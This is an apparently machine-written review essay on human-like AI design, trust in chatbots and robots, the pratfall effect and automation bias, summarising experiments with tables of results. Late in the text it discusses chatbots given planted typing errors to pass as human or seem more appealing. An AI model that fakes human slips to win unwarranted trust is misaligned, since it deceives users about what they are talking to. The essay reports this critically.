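*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested human-like design on a much larger scale. The 3,500 participants, from ten countries, chatted in their own languages with OpenAI's GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) about everyday subjects such as food. All knew they were talking to a chatbot.

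In the first of two experiments, 1,100 people talked to the chatbot for about four minutes. Afterwards, 68 percent rated it as at least somewhat human-like, and 75 percent as at least somewhat conscious. But when participants explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned consciousness. They cited how well the conversation flowed (32 percent), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24 percent) and how fast it replied (23 percent). Asking people in a questionnaire whether a chatbot is conscious may give them the idea.

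People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the chatbot as seeming more human, on average (3.98 on a five-point scale), than people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea did (3.29).

The second experiment, with 2,400 people in six of the countries, varied two sets of features independently:

| | Human-like version | Machine-like version |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A name (Alex or a local equivalent), a human emoji, informal writing, replies of varying speed and length | A robot emoji and quick, neutral, consistent replies |
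| Sociability | Warm and empathetic, asked follow-up questions, adapted to the user's style | Factual and focused on the task |

Together, the human-like features raised the chatbot's human-likeness rating by 0.39 points. They did not significantly change how intelligent or competent it seemed. The paper reports that human-like design increased anthropomorphism in every country, but the combined features had a statistically significant effect only in Brazil, Germany and the United States, not in Egypt, India or Japan.

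The researchers measured trust through behaviour, using a game in which each participant received 100 points, worth real money, and could send some to the chatbot. The researchers tripled whatever the participant sent, and the chatbot then decided how much to return. Someone who sends 40 points keeps 60, and the chatbot gets 120. If it returns half, the participant finishes with 120 points, but if it returns nothing, the participant finishes with 60.

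People sent almost the same amount to the most human-like chatbot as to the least human-like one (d = 0.002), and the experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations or more. But they wrote more messages to the human-like chatbot (d = 0.25), so the human-like features affected their behavior.

The game tests whether people expect a chatbot to be generous, not whether they expect it to be right, so someone could keep all 100 points and still follow its cooking advice. The researchers also told participants that the chatbot wanted to maximise its own points, which is a good reason to send it nothing, regardless of its name. But the questionnaire asked people directly whether they trusted the chatbot and its information, and human-like design produced no significant overall increase there either.

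The results differed between countries. In Brazil, human-like design raised self-reported trust and made people more eager to use the AI again and to see it as a friend. In Japan, human-like design without the extra sociability lowered all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people in Japan are more familiar with human-like machines, so they notice more quickly when one seems inauthentic.

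That explanation came after the results, and the differences themselves are uncertain, partly because only about 100 people in each country used each version. The paper also charts six outcomes for three versions in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons, and about five would look significant by chance even if the design had no effect. The overall finding on trust is much more certain than the contrast between Brazil and Japan. Three of the four authors work for Google, which sells chatbots and would benefit if human-like ones were less risky than critics fear.

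### Warmth, competence and topic

Human-like design may often fail to raise trust because it doesn't make a machine seem better at its job. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied a chatbot's warmth and competence separately. They instructed the chatbot, which was based on Google's Gemini 2.0, to show a minimal, medium or maximal level of each, and 58 people tried every combination. Another 57 people talked to versions that differed in cognitive empathy (working out what the user feels) and affective empathy (seeming to share the feeling). The participants, whose average age was 21, rated the chatbot on seven-point scales.

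| Quality raised from minimal to maximal | Change in human-likeness | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | Not significant | +2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | Not significant |

Competence affected trust nearly four times as much as warmth did, but it did not make the chatbot seem significantly more human. Medium warmth raised trust about as much as maximal warmth. However, these ratings reflect how competent the chatbot seemed, and an answer can seem competent even when it is wrong.

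Each participant talked with the chatbot about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. Kadambi and colleagues expected the chatbot to seem more human on personal topics and to earn more trust on factual ones. In the main analysis, topic explained little, and no two topics differed significantly after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper's abstract reports that personal topics strengthened the effects, but this finding comes from narrower analyses of small groups.

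In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people ask a simulated chatbot how to invest their savings, a topic where misplaced trust could be expensive. They made eight versions of the chatbot by varying its name ("David" or "bot#156"), its picture (a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer) and its writing style (friendly or machine-like). The friendly style made the chatbot seem 0.29 points more human on a seven-point scale, and the photograph made it seem 0.20 points more human. The name made almost no difference (0.01 points).

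Trust did not differ significantly between the eight versions of the chatbot. But people who saw the chatbot as more human trusted it more. The correlation was 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for emotional trust. Reani and colleagues conclude that human-like cues raise trust indirectly, by making the chatbot seem human. These correlations could also arise because people who like a chatbot rate it highly on everything.

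The experiment can't easily settle this, because the most human-like version seemed only 0.57 points more human than the most machine-like one. Even if seeming human accounted for the whole correlation, this difference would raise trust in the chatbot's competence by only about 0.12 points, too little to detect reliably with about 157 people per version.

The participants also rated how risky it would be to follow the advice. Among people who said they knew little about finance, those who found the chatbot more human trusted its competence more and, through that trust, saw less risk. Among people who said they knew a lot, those who found it more human saw more risk overall. A chatbot's small talk is not evidence of whether an investment is sound, so both groups may have judged the risk by something irrelevant to it.

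### The dread of betrayal

Seeming human could also make people trust AI less, if they fear betrayal more from something that appears to act on purpose. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* summarises this argument, which the management researchers Bart Vanneste and Phanish Puranam developed.

1. People credit a human-like machine with agency, the capacity to think, plan and act.
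2. A machine with agency seems more capable, which raises trust.
3. It also seems more responsible for what it does, so people pay more attention to the machine and less to its makers. "The more animated the puppet, the less noticeable its strings are."
4. If it fails them, people expect to feel betrayed and not just disappointed, and this prospect lowers trust.
5. So making a machine more human-like can raise or lower trust, depending on whether people gain more confidence in its ability than they lose to the fear of betrayal.

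The argument doesn't depend on whether a machine can really betray anyone, which many philosophers deny. The fear is enough.

In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's experiments, reported in *Trust, risk and betrayal* (2004), people demanded better odds before risking money on a stranger's honesty than on a lottery with the same payoffs. For example, someone might enter the lottery with a 40 percent chance of winning but trust a stranger only if at least half of all strangers were honest. In *Till Tech Do Us Part* (2025), Kormylo, Adjerid and colleagues describe this "betrayal aversion" as one possible reason people reject expert advice. If they are right, an algorithm that seems to have no mind could have an advantage over a human expert.

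Experiments have so far given little support to the argument that fear of betrayal lowers trust in human-like machines. De Visser and colleagues found that participants kept more trust in human-like advisers as the advice got worse, although a feeling of betrayal should have made them lose trust faster. The trust game that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran in six countries is a closer test, because a chatbot that keeps the money gains by letting the participant down. People did not send less to the human-like chatbot, as they would have if the fear of betrayal outweighed everything else.

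Greater confidence in the human-like chatbot could have masked a fear of betrayal, but people did not see it as more competent. They did not see it as more conscious either, so perhaps they did not think it had enough agency to betray them. Financially knowledgeable people saw more risk in a human-like adviser, which fits the betrayal argument better, although they may just have found its chatty style unprofessional.

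Since the theory allows trust to move in either direction, a rise or fall in average trust can't refute it. A better test would copy the lottery experiments by giving two machines the same chance of letting people down, making one seem more capable of choosing, and seeing whether people demand better odds from that one.

### Trust won by manner and trust won by performance

People can come to trust a machine because of its manner, such as its looks, voice or friendliness, or because of how well it performs. Manner can matter more. In *Brains or Beauty* (2017), people searched for answers with the help of virtual agents. An agent's attractiveness had more influence than its reliability on how trustworthy and accurate people thought it was. But Kadambi and colleagues found that competence mattered far more than warmth. One possible explanation is that people rely on manner when they can't easily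 judge the quality of the answers.

Carter and colleagues separated a human-like manner from useful information in an experiment with a simulated submarine periscope. Students identified 96 ships with help from SAM, a talking program that was right half the time overall: always in clear weather, half the time in haze and never in fog. SAM appeared as either a humanoid robot or a camera lens. Its voice was monotone for some students and rose and fell at random for others. For a third group, its voice rose, as in a question, on whichever part of an answer was wrong. The researchers told this group what the changes in tone meant.

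The random voice seemed more human than the monotone, but it did not help students decide when to accept SAM's advice. Carter and colleagues measured this with d′, a score that rises as people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The average score was 2.1 with the monotone, 2.2 with the random voice and 4.5 with the informative voice. Someone with a score of 2.1 might accept 85 percent of the right answers and 15 percent of the wrong ones, while someone with 4.5 might accept 99 percent and 1 percent.

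Students trusted SAM equally whether they saw the robot or the lens. But they rated the two as about equally human, so this comparison is a weak test of whether a human-like appearance affects trust.

The informative voice had an unrealistic advantage because it always signalled SAM's mistakes correctly. A red light could have given the same warning, but the experiment had no red-light group for comparison. The experiment therefore supports telling people when a machine is likely to be wrong, but it does not show that a human voice does this better than other signals.

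When people trust a program because it performs well, their trust falls if its performance does, which gives them some protection. If a company only makes its program friendlier, the program makes as many mistakes as before, and any extra trust applies to its wrong answers as much as to its right ones.

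## When a mistake makes a machine seem more human

A mistake counts against a machine's performance, but it may also make the machine's manner more appealing. *Imperfectly Human* (Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch, 2024) mentions programmers who deliberately put typing errors into their chatbots, hoping to do better in a yearly contest for programs that try to pass as human.

If such errors work, a machine could gain trust by getting something wrong. The argument runs as follows.

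1. A visible mistake makes a machine seem more human.
2. People like a machine more when it seems more human.
3. People trust a machine more when they like it.
4. People rely on a machine more when they trust it.
5. So a visible mistake can make people rely on a machine more.

Even if seeming more human leads people to like a machine more, then trust it more, then rely on it more, the effect may shrink at each step. Suppose a mistake makes a machine seem half a standard deviation more human, and each later effect is half the size of the one before. Liking then rises by 0.25 standard deviations, trust by 0.125 and reliance by only about 0.06. The mistake also gives people a direct reason to rely on the machine less, because it shows that the machine can be wrong. Reliance rises overall only if the increase from seeming more human is larger than this direct decrease.

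### Unpredictable gadgets

*Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) provides the best-known evidence that misbehaviour makes machines seem human. It tested Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's idea that people see minds in machines partly to make sense of the machines.

They began by asking 112 students about their computers. The more often a student's computer went wrong, the more it seemed to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52 in one group) or beliefs and desires (0.34 in another). Of their six studies, only this one was about malfunctions, and it can't show whether the malfunctions caused these impressions. Students who knew little about computers may have had more problems with them and also found them more mysterious.

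Three experiments then varied how predictable a machine was. In two, people read about gadgets such as Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels. Some read that the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. Others read that it would do one or the other. In the third, museum visitors asked a robot, Asimo, ten yes-or-no questions. Asimo ignored the questions and answered at random, giving the same answer eight times out of ten in the predictable versions and five times out of ten in the unpredictable one. The table shows how far people thought the machines had minds, intentions or feelings.

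| Machine | Participants | Scale | Predictable | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 gadgets | 32 | 1 to 7 | 1.69 | 2.02 |
| Gadgets, rated in a brain scanner | 23 | 1 to 5 | 1.58 | 2.73 |
| Asimo | 55 | 1 to 5 | 1.57 (mostly "yes"), 1.26 (mostly "no") | 1.87 |

In the scanner, unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in a brain region that people use to think about other minds. Waytz and colleagues took this as a sign that participants were not just using "mind" as a figure of speech. The region also handles rewards and surprises, though a wider analysis found that it was working with other areas involved in thinking about people.

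Wanting to predict a machine seems to have a similar effect. In another experiment, 63 people watched videos of a robot, and the researchers offered some of them $1 for each correct prediction of its next action. Those people rated the robot 2.20 out of 7 for having a mind, while the others rated it 1.65, although it behaved identically for both groups.

In the last study, 42 people described a puppy, a robot, an alarm clock and some moving shapes, two of them in human terms and two objectively. They felt they could better understand and predict the things they had described in human terms. Nobody checked whether they really could, and the feeling may be misleading, as it seems to have been with Dreyfuss and Raux's named chatbot.

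These experiments give some support to the argument's first step, but most of the ratings were near the bottom of the scale. An unpredictable gadget seemed slightly less mindless than a predictable one, but still far from human. Being unpredictable is also different from making a mistake. Clocky does its job whichever way it gets its owner out of bed, while a skin-diagnosis program that misreads every tattoo is predictably wrong. If people see minds in machines to explain surprises, a fault should stop making a machine seem human once users come to expect that fault.

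### A robot that points the wrong way

*To Err is Human(-like)* (Salem, Eyssel and colleagues, 2013) tested something closer to a mistake. Sixty-two people each put away nine kitchen items while a Honda humanoid robot told them where each item belonged. For some participants the robot only spoke, and for others it also made gestures that matched its words. For the rest, just over half of its gestures contradicted its words, so it might tell someone to put a bowl in the upper cupboard while pointing at the floor.

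| | Speech only | Matching gestures | Partly mismatched gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness (1 to 5) | 1.98 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Liking (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 3.92 | 4.36 |
| Wish to live with the robot (1 to 5) | 2.63 | 2.95 | 3.90 |
| Items not put away correctly | 2.8% | 2.7% | 11.1% |

People gave the self-contradicting robot the highest ratings, even though they made about four times as many errors with it. Several told the experimenter that it was "cheeky" or had been trying to fool them. They seem to have explained its behaviour by assuming it had an intention, as Waytz and colleagues would predict.

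However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the mismatch. The self-contradicting robot scored significantly higher than the robot that only spoke, but this could be because it gestured at all, not because its gestures were wrong. Its advantage in human-likeness and liking over the robot whose gestures matched could be due to chance. The human-likeness score also averaged ten traits, including "distractible", "nervous" and "impatient", so a participant who thought the robot seemed distracted because it pointed the wrong way would have raised its score.

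Whether people see a machine's behaviour as intentional or as a glitch may depend on small details. *To err is robot* (Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which a robot cheated at rock–paper–scissors. People thought it was cheating deliberately when it changed its hand gesture, but malfunctioning when it announced a different gesture from the one it had made.

The number of mistakes could matter too. In *To err makes human*, Krabbes, Queck and colleagues had NAO, a small humanoid robot, help people with a quiz while making fewer mistakes than an average person, about as many, or more. The robot spoke in either a dominant or a submissive way. If mistakes make a machine seem human because humans make them too, the robot with an ordinary human error rate should seem the most human, and one that fails far more often may just seem broken. Their conference abstract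 reports no results, so it isn't evidence for or against this prediction.

### Typing errors and failures to understand

Bluvstein and colleagues studied a much smaller mistake, a typing error in an online chat. Their experiments involved 3,399 people in all. In one, 518 people answered questions from an automated chat agent. Some saw it write "helo" and then correct this to "help", some saw the error left uncorrected, and some saw no error. On a seven-point scale of human-likeness, the agent scored 4.07 when it corrected its errors, 3.50 when it left them and 3.45 when it made none. An error by itself made no difference. The researchers suggest that a correction shows someone paying attention to the conversation and caring how they come across.

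In another experiment, 386 people watched an agent type a greeting. The researchers told some that the agent was a chatbot and others that it was a human employee, and left the rest to guess.

| What participants knew about the agent | No typing error | Corrected error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.14 | 4.97 | 1.83 |
| It was a human | 3.78 | 5.30 | 1.52 |
| It was a chatbot | 2.53 | 3.25 | 0.72 |

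When people don't know whether a chat agent is human, a corrected typing error is good evidence that it is. Suppose half of all chat agents are human, and that humans correct a typing error in 10 percent of their greetings while chatbots do so in 1 percent. Someone who sees a correction should then be about 91 percent sure that the agent is human (10/11). That is a sensible guess about whether the agent is human, which is different from seeing human qualities in a machine. The bottom row tests the argument better, because those participants knew they were watching a chatbot. They still showed the effect, though it was less than half as large.

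Other failures make chatbots seem less human. In *Effects of Humanlikeness and Conversational Breakdown on Trust in Chatbots*, Law, Følstad and van As (2022) asked 251 people to use a fictional bank's chatbot to find out about interest rates, apply for a loan and book an appointment. Some used a human-like version with a person's name, a picture and a chatty style, and others used a plain one. In some versions, the chatbot failed to understand the question about applying for a loan and asked the customer to reword it. It then either understood the new wording or gave up. All ratings are out of 7.

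| Rating | Version | No failure | Understood second time | Never understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | Human-like | 4.35 | 3.53 | 2.92 |
| Human-likeness | Plain | 3.18 | 3.09 | 2.57 |
| General trust | Human-like | 5.32 | 4.84 | 3.46 |
| General trust | Plain | 4.72 | 4.59 | 3.29 |

The chatbot that never understood seemed significantly less human than the one that worked. The chatbot that recovered did not seem more human for its mistake, whereas the agent that corrected its own typing did. But in the bank's chat, the customer fixed the problem by finding words the program could handle, and the chatbot showed no sign of noticing what had gone wrong.

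The two failures also differ in how human they are. Everyone hits the wrong key sometimes, but few bank clerks would be confused by a customer asking how to apply for a loan. A machine can seem more human when it makes a mistake that people also make, but a mistake no person would make shows that it is a machine. Similarly, parents lost more trust in Dewey, the parenting chatbot, after baffling answers than after understandable ones.

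### Spilled coffee and faulty robots

The pratfall effect is the idea that a mistake can make someone more likeable. It comes from an experiment that Elliot Aronson and colleagues published in 1966. Students heard a recording of someone trying out for a quiz team, and in some versions he spilled coffee on himself. The spill made him more likeable if he had answered nearly every question correctly, but less likeable if his performance had been mediocre. Aronson's explanation was that very able people can seem superhuman and distant, and that a blunder makes them seem less so.

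Robots might benefit in the same way, because films and news reports often present them as flawless. Mirnig and colleagues tested this with 45 people, most of them students, who answered a NAO robot's questions and then followed its instructions for building with Lego. For 21 of them, the robot made eight mistakes, which included interrupting, falling silent for 15 seconds, getting stuck repeating the word "yellow", telling people to throw bricks on the floor and failing to grasp an object. Participants then rated the robot from 1 to 5.

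| Rating | Error-free robot | Faulty robot |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 3.93 | 4.30 |
| Human-likeness | 2.33 | 1.97 |
| Intelligence | 3.23 | 3.33 |

People liked the faulty robot more, but they did not find it more human. Its human-likeness score was lower, though the difference could be due to chance. Something else must have made it likeable. It may have been funny, since laughter was one of the most typical reactions to its mistakes. The result for liking is not very secure either (p = 0.044), because a standard correction for comparing three ratings would require a p-value below about 0.017.

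A machine can also seem more human but less appealing. Waytz and colleagues found that people thought the unpredictable gadgets had more of a mind but rated them less attractive (2.77 compared with 3.44 out of 7) and less efficient (3.34 compared with 4.11). Asimo's unpredictable answers did not affect how much people liked it. The researchers suggest that the appeal of unpredictability depends on what a machine is for. People may enjoy some wilfulness in a pet or a friend, but they want an alarm clock to go off when they set it to.

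How human a machine seems therefore often doesn't match how much people like it. Both rose for the kitchen robot that contradicted itself, but even there the experiment can't show that one caused the other.

The timing of a mistake may also matter. Mirnig and colleagues summarise research by Gompei and Umemuro in which people seemed to find a robot less sincere when it made speech errors early in a conversation, and more familiar when it made them later. This would fit Aronson's result, because a robot that has spoken fluently for a while has had time to show its competence.

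### Liking a robot, trusting it and obeying it

People can like a machine more because of its mistakes and still think less of its ability. Mirnig and colleagues describe an experiment by Marco Ragni and others in which people competed against a robot in reasoning and memory tasks. When the robot made errors, participants enjoyed the contest more, but they rated the robot less competent, reliable and intelligent, and did worse at the tasks.

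Corrected typing errors are the best evidence for the argument, because they sometimes improved people's expectations of the agent. In the experiment where people watched a greeting, they rated the agent's likely helpfulness at 4.59 out of 7 when it corrected an error and 4.10 when it made none. In a separate experiment with 385 people, who rated an automated agent after a real conversation with it, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance (4.91 compared with 4.70). Bluvstein and colleagues also report that people were fairly consistently more willing to take a recommendation from an agent that had corrected an error. But participants only stated their willingness and did not have to act on advice that could turn out to be wrong.

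When a machine failed at the job itself, trust fell. Customers of the fictional bank rated their trust in the human-like chatbot's help with the loan application at 5.64 if it worked and 1.40 if it never understood them. For the plain version, the ratings were 4.77 and 1.33. Law and colleagues found no sign that the human-like design reduced the loss of trust, contrary to what De Visser's experiments on "trust resilience" would suggest. But when the chatbot then successfully booked an appointment, people trusted it with that task about as much as if nothing had gone wrong, so their trust was fairly well calibrated.

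People can also trust a machine less after a mistake yet still rely on it. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) had people interact with a home companion robot that behaved either correctly or faultily and made some unusual requests. According to Mirnig and colleagues, participants thought the faulty robot significantly less trustworthy and reliable, but its faults did not affect how they performed the tasks. Paul Robinette and others found that people in simulated emergencies thought worse of a guide robot after it made an error, but this did not affect whether they followed it the next time.

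These results cast doubt on the argument's last step, because if people keep following a robot they have come to distrust, a little extra trust may not make them follow it more. They may have obeyed because they assumed the researchers had approved the requests, or because they saw no better way out of the building. In either case, their opinion of the robot would have had little influence on what they did.

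### Pepper's bad manners and bad arguments

Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, measured trust and reliance together while a robot made mistakes. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled from a script. Half met an expressive Pepper that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and murmured "uh-huh". The other half met one that said the same things without moving.

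Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes three sessions that each man had with the robot, Pepper. The sessions began with small talk about subjects such as travel or music. The man then chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for a different one. He also ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's criticism and could change his ranking. Pepper behaved well in the first two sessions. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, asked the man to repeat himself and gave illogical reasons for its choices.

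After each session, the men filled in a questionnaire about trust. The researchers also counted how often the men changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion, used a forehead sensor to track activity at the front of the brain, and took saliva samples to measure oxytocin, a hormone often linked to bonding.

Pepper's mistakes cut its influence on decisions by more than half, and trust in both versions of the robot fell sharply. Even the expressive version did not benefit, though it should have had the best chance if mistakes earned trust by making a robot seem human.

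The men's brains did respond differently to the two versions. When the expressive Pepper made mistakes, activity rose in areas that people use to detect broken norms and work out what others intend. Oxytocin rose too, and men with more of it trusted Pepper less and followed its advice less often. The researchers think the men treated the expressive robot's mistakes more like bad behaviour and the motionless robot's mistakes more like technical faults.

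On this interpretation, seeming human made the mistakes matter more, as in Vanneste and Puranam's argument about betrayal. But the evidence is indirect. The brain areas involved have other functions, and nobody reported whether the men felt betrayed. The sequence from brain activity to oxytocin to lower trust to less influence comes from exploratory analyses, with about 25 men for each version. Further checks, including varying the order of the sessions, gave the hormone result only weak support.

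Accounts of the study also disagree about its main practical lesson. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot. *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), by four of the researchers, is more careful than its headline. They write that mistakes damaged both trust in the robot and its influence, whether or not it was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains handled the mistakes. They add that all the participants were young men, that the study used only one robot design and that the sensor could not reach deeper parts of the brain.

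Another difficulty is that Pepper became rude and illogical at the same time. The men may have minded the interruptions, or they may have sensibly ignored its advice because its reasons were bad. An experiment with one robot that interrupts but argues well, and another that is polite but argues badly, could separate these explanations.

### Harmless blunders and wrong advice

The mistakes that helped machines had little to do with whether their advice was right. A typo is not evidence that a customer service agent will give the wrong answer, just as spilling coffee is not evidence that someone is bad at quizzes. The faulty Lego robot didn't give anyone important information. The kitchen robot did give instructions, but its spoken ones were always correct, so people who ignored its arm movements could put everything in the right place.

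Suppose a chatbot that has answered several questions well writes "melanona" and immediately corrects it to "melanoma". A patient may find the slip endearing, and it gives them no reason to doubt the diagnosis. If the chatbot instead calls a melanoma a bruise, the patient has reason to doubt its ability to diagnose. An apology may make the chatbot seem more considerate, but it doesn't correct the diagnosis.

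*The impact of peoples' personal dispositions and personalities on their trust* describes a study in which people followed an interactive story about a household robot that made small or big errors. Bigger errors reduced their trust more. A mistake is therefore most likely to be harmless, and perhaps helpful, when it is a small social blunder, is promptly corrected, and comes from a machine that has already proved competent. No experiment has yet shown that such a blunder makes people rely on a machine more when its advice has real consequences.

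The kitchen experiment is also a reason not to treat likeability as a sign of success. People most wanted to live with the robot that caused the most errors. A misplaced bowl mattered little, but a robot that handed out medicine could be just as likeable while pointing to the wrong bottle.

A company could still plant a few harmless errors to make its chatbot more appealing. Any trust it gained would be unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because the errors would be unrelated to how well the chatbot worked. Bluvstein and colleagues warn that companies might use their findings to pass chatbots off as people, and recommend telling customers what they are talking to. The errors would also become less convincing as more chatbots made them. If chatbots corrected typing errors in 10 percent of their greetings, as often as the humans in the earlier example, the chance that an agent who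 made a correction was human would return to 50 percent.

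## Accepting a machine's mistakes

The mistakes in the robot and typing-error experiments were hard to miss. Many machine errors go unnoticed, though, and an unnoticed error can't make a machine seem more human or less trustworthy. People also accept some errors even when the evidence against them is clearly visible.

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Researchers first studied it in aviation and healthcare. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article about hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people use a machine's cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

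### Bad advice, missed warnings and sensible deference

The same definition covers two kinds of error. A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice, as when software that marks suspicious areas on chest scans marks a harmless scar and the doctor orders a biopsy. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the software marks nothing on a scan that contains a tumour and the doctor sends the patient home.

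Omission errors may be harder to avoid. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine labels a case normal. A false alarm shows the doctor where to look, but to catch a missed tumour the doctor has to search the whole scan.

Complacency is a related problem, in which people check a machine less often than they should. A doctor who opens only one scan in ten is complacent if the job requires opening more. Automation bias can occur without complacency, as when a doctor opens every scan but gives the software's reading too much weight.

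Both differ from sensible deference to a more accurate machine. The trainee who works with Program B does best by following every answer, including the wrong ones, because the trainee would make twice as many mistakes alone. Accepting a machine's mistake is therefore a sign of bias only if the person could have done better with the time and information available.

This makes over-reliance rates hard to interpret. Cases where people abandon a correct answer seem more informative. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes radiology and pathology research in which wrong AI prompts led doctors to reverse correct diagnoses. But a doctor who gives up one right answer for every five wrong ones the software corrects is still better off following its advice.

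### How attention drifts away from a reliable machine

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both problems and concluded that attention plays a central part in each.

1. A person has several things to do and can't attend to all of them at once.
2. One of them is watching a machine that nearly always works, so checking it rarely turns anything up.
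3. The person's attention moves to the tasks that seem to need it more.
4. When the machine does fail, the person is attending to something else and misses the failure.

In the studies Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, people became complacent when manual tasks competed for their attention. Both experts and beginners were prone to this, and practice alone did not eliminate it. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias depends on similar processes. Someone can even glance at contradicting evidence on the screen without taking it in.

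*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire on the subject, cites research in which people caught a smaller share of a machine's failures when it was more reliable. Even when the machine was unreliable, they caught a smaller share than people who did the whole task by hand.

A more reliable machine doesn't necessarily lead to more harm. Suppose a doctor replaces an old program for reading scans with a better one and starts checking fewer of its readings. The doctor picks the scans to check at random and catches every mistake in them.

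| | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes per 1,000 scans | 100 | 20 |
| Share of scans the doctor checks | 80% | 20% |
| Mistakes the doctor catches | 80 | 4 |
| Mistakes that get through | 20 | 16 |

The doctor now misses 80 percent of the program's mistakes instead of 20 percent, but fewer mistakes reach patients (16 instead of 20), and the doctor has 600 fewer scans to check. Whether the doctor has become complacent depends on how much harm those 16 mistakes do and what the doctor does with the time saved. If the doctor stops checking altogether, 20 mistakes reach patients, as many as before, and patients gain nothing from a program that makes a fifth as many mistakes.

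Complacency is usually defined as checking a machine less often than one should, but outside the laboratory nobody may know how often that is. So a missed failure doesn't prove on its own that anyone was careless. A machine that becomes less reliable without any outward sign is more worrying. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* gives the example of a program that is given an unfamiliar kind of image and still predicts a low risk of cancer with high confidence. A busy clinician who has learned that the program is usually right has no cue to start checking again.

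### Following a robot through smoke

People followed a robot that they had just watched get lost, and drifting attention can't explain why. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had volunteers follow an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, and for about half of them it navigated badly. A hidden operator steered it into the wrong room and made it circle twice, according to *In emergencies, should you trust a robot?* (2016), an account from Georgia Tech, where the researchers worked.

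The volunteers then completed a survey and read a magazine article behind a closed door, while the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, lit up in red. It pointed them towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, away from the doorway they had entered through, which was marked with exit signs.

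All 26 people who chose a way out followed the robot, whether or not it had got lost earlier. Two others never left the room, and the researchers excluded two more, according to Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016).

In smaller variations of the experiment with other volunteers, some people followed the robot even though an experimenter had told them it was broken. People began to question it when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, but a few still obeyed when it pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

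Robinette and colleagues suggest that the robot became an authority figure for people under time pressure. Some participants mentioned the sign on its side. In earlier computer simulations, which had no smoke or alarm, people did not trust a robot after it made mistakes, so urgency may matter. The volunteers, who were in a university building, may instead have guessed that the emergency was staged and followed the robot because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. This is hard to rule out, because researchers cannot make people believe they are in a real fire without putting them through something close to one.

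The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers as concluding that such robots must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning". Their results cast doubt on the second option, since telling people that the robot had broken down did not reliably stop them from following it. In a 2024 lecture, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, still reported that people tend to trust evacuation robots too much.

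### Greek teachers and a mark of 5 out of 10

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes a larger and more recent experiment, which tested 1,339 working teachers in Greece on a task they knew well. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, in or near the teacher's own subject, with a checklist showing which of its five answers were right. The exercise already had a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI grading system had.

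The mark was always wrong. The student deserved 8 for four right answers in the harsh version and 2 for one right answer in the lenient version. The work and the mark were the same under both labels, so any difference between the two groups had to come from the label.

The teachers then gave their own mark. The researchers called its distance from the fair mark, in either direction, the "grading fairness gap". A teacher who left the harsh mark of 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who raised it to 7 had a gap of 1.

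| Version | Fair mark | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, the remaining unfairness was 22 percent larger under the AI label (0.30 marks more, against an average of 1.38 under the colleague label), after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county, age, experience and other characteristics. Without that adjustment, the difference was 0.20 marks, or 14 percent. Either way, the student lost only a fraction of a mark because of the label. If no teacher overcorrected, a student who deserved 8 ended up with about 6.6 on average after a colleague's mistake and 6.4 after the AI's.

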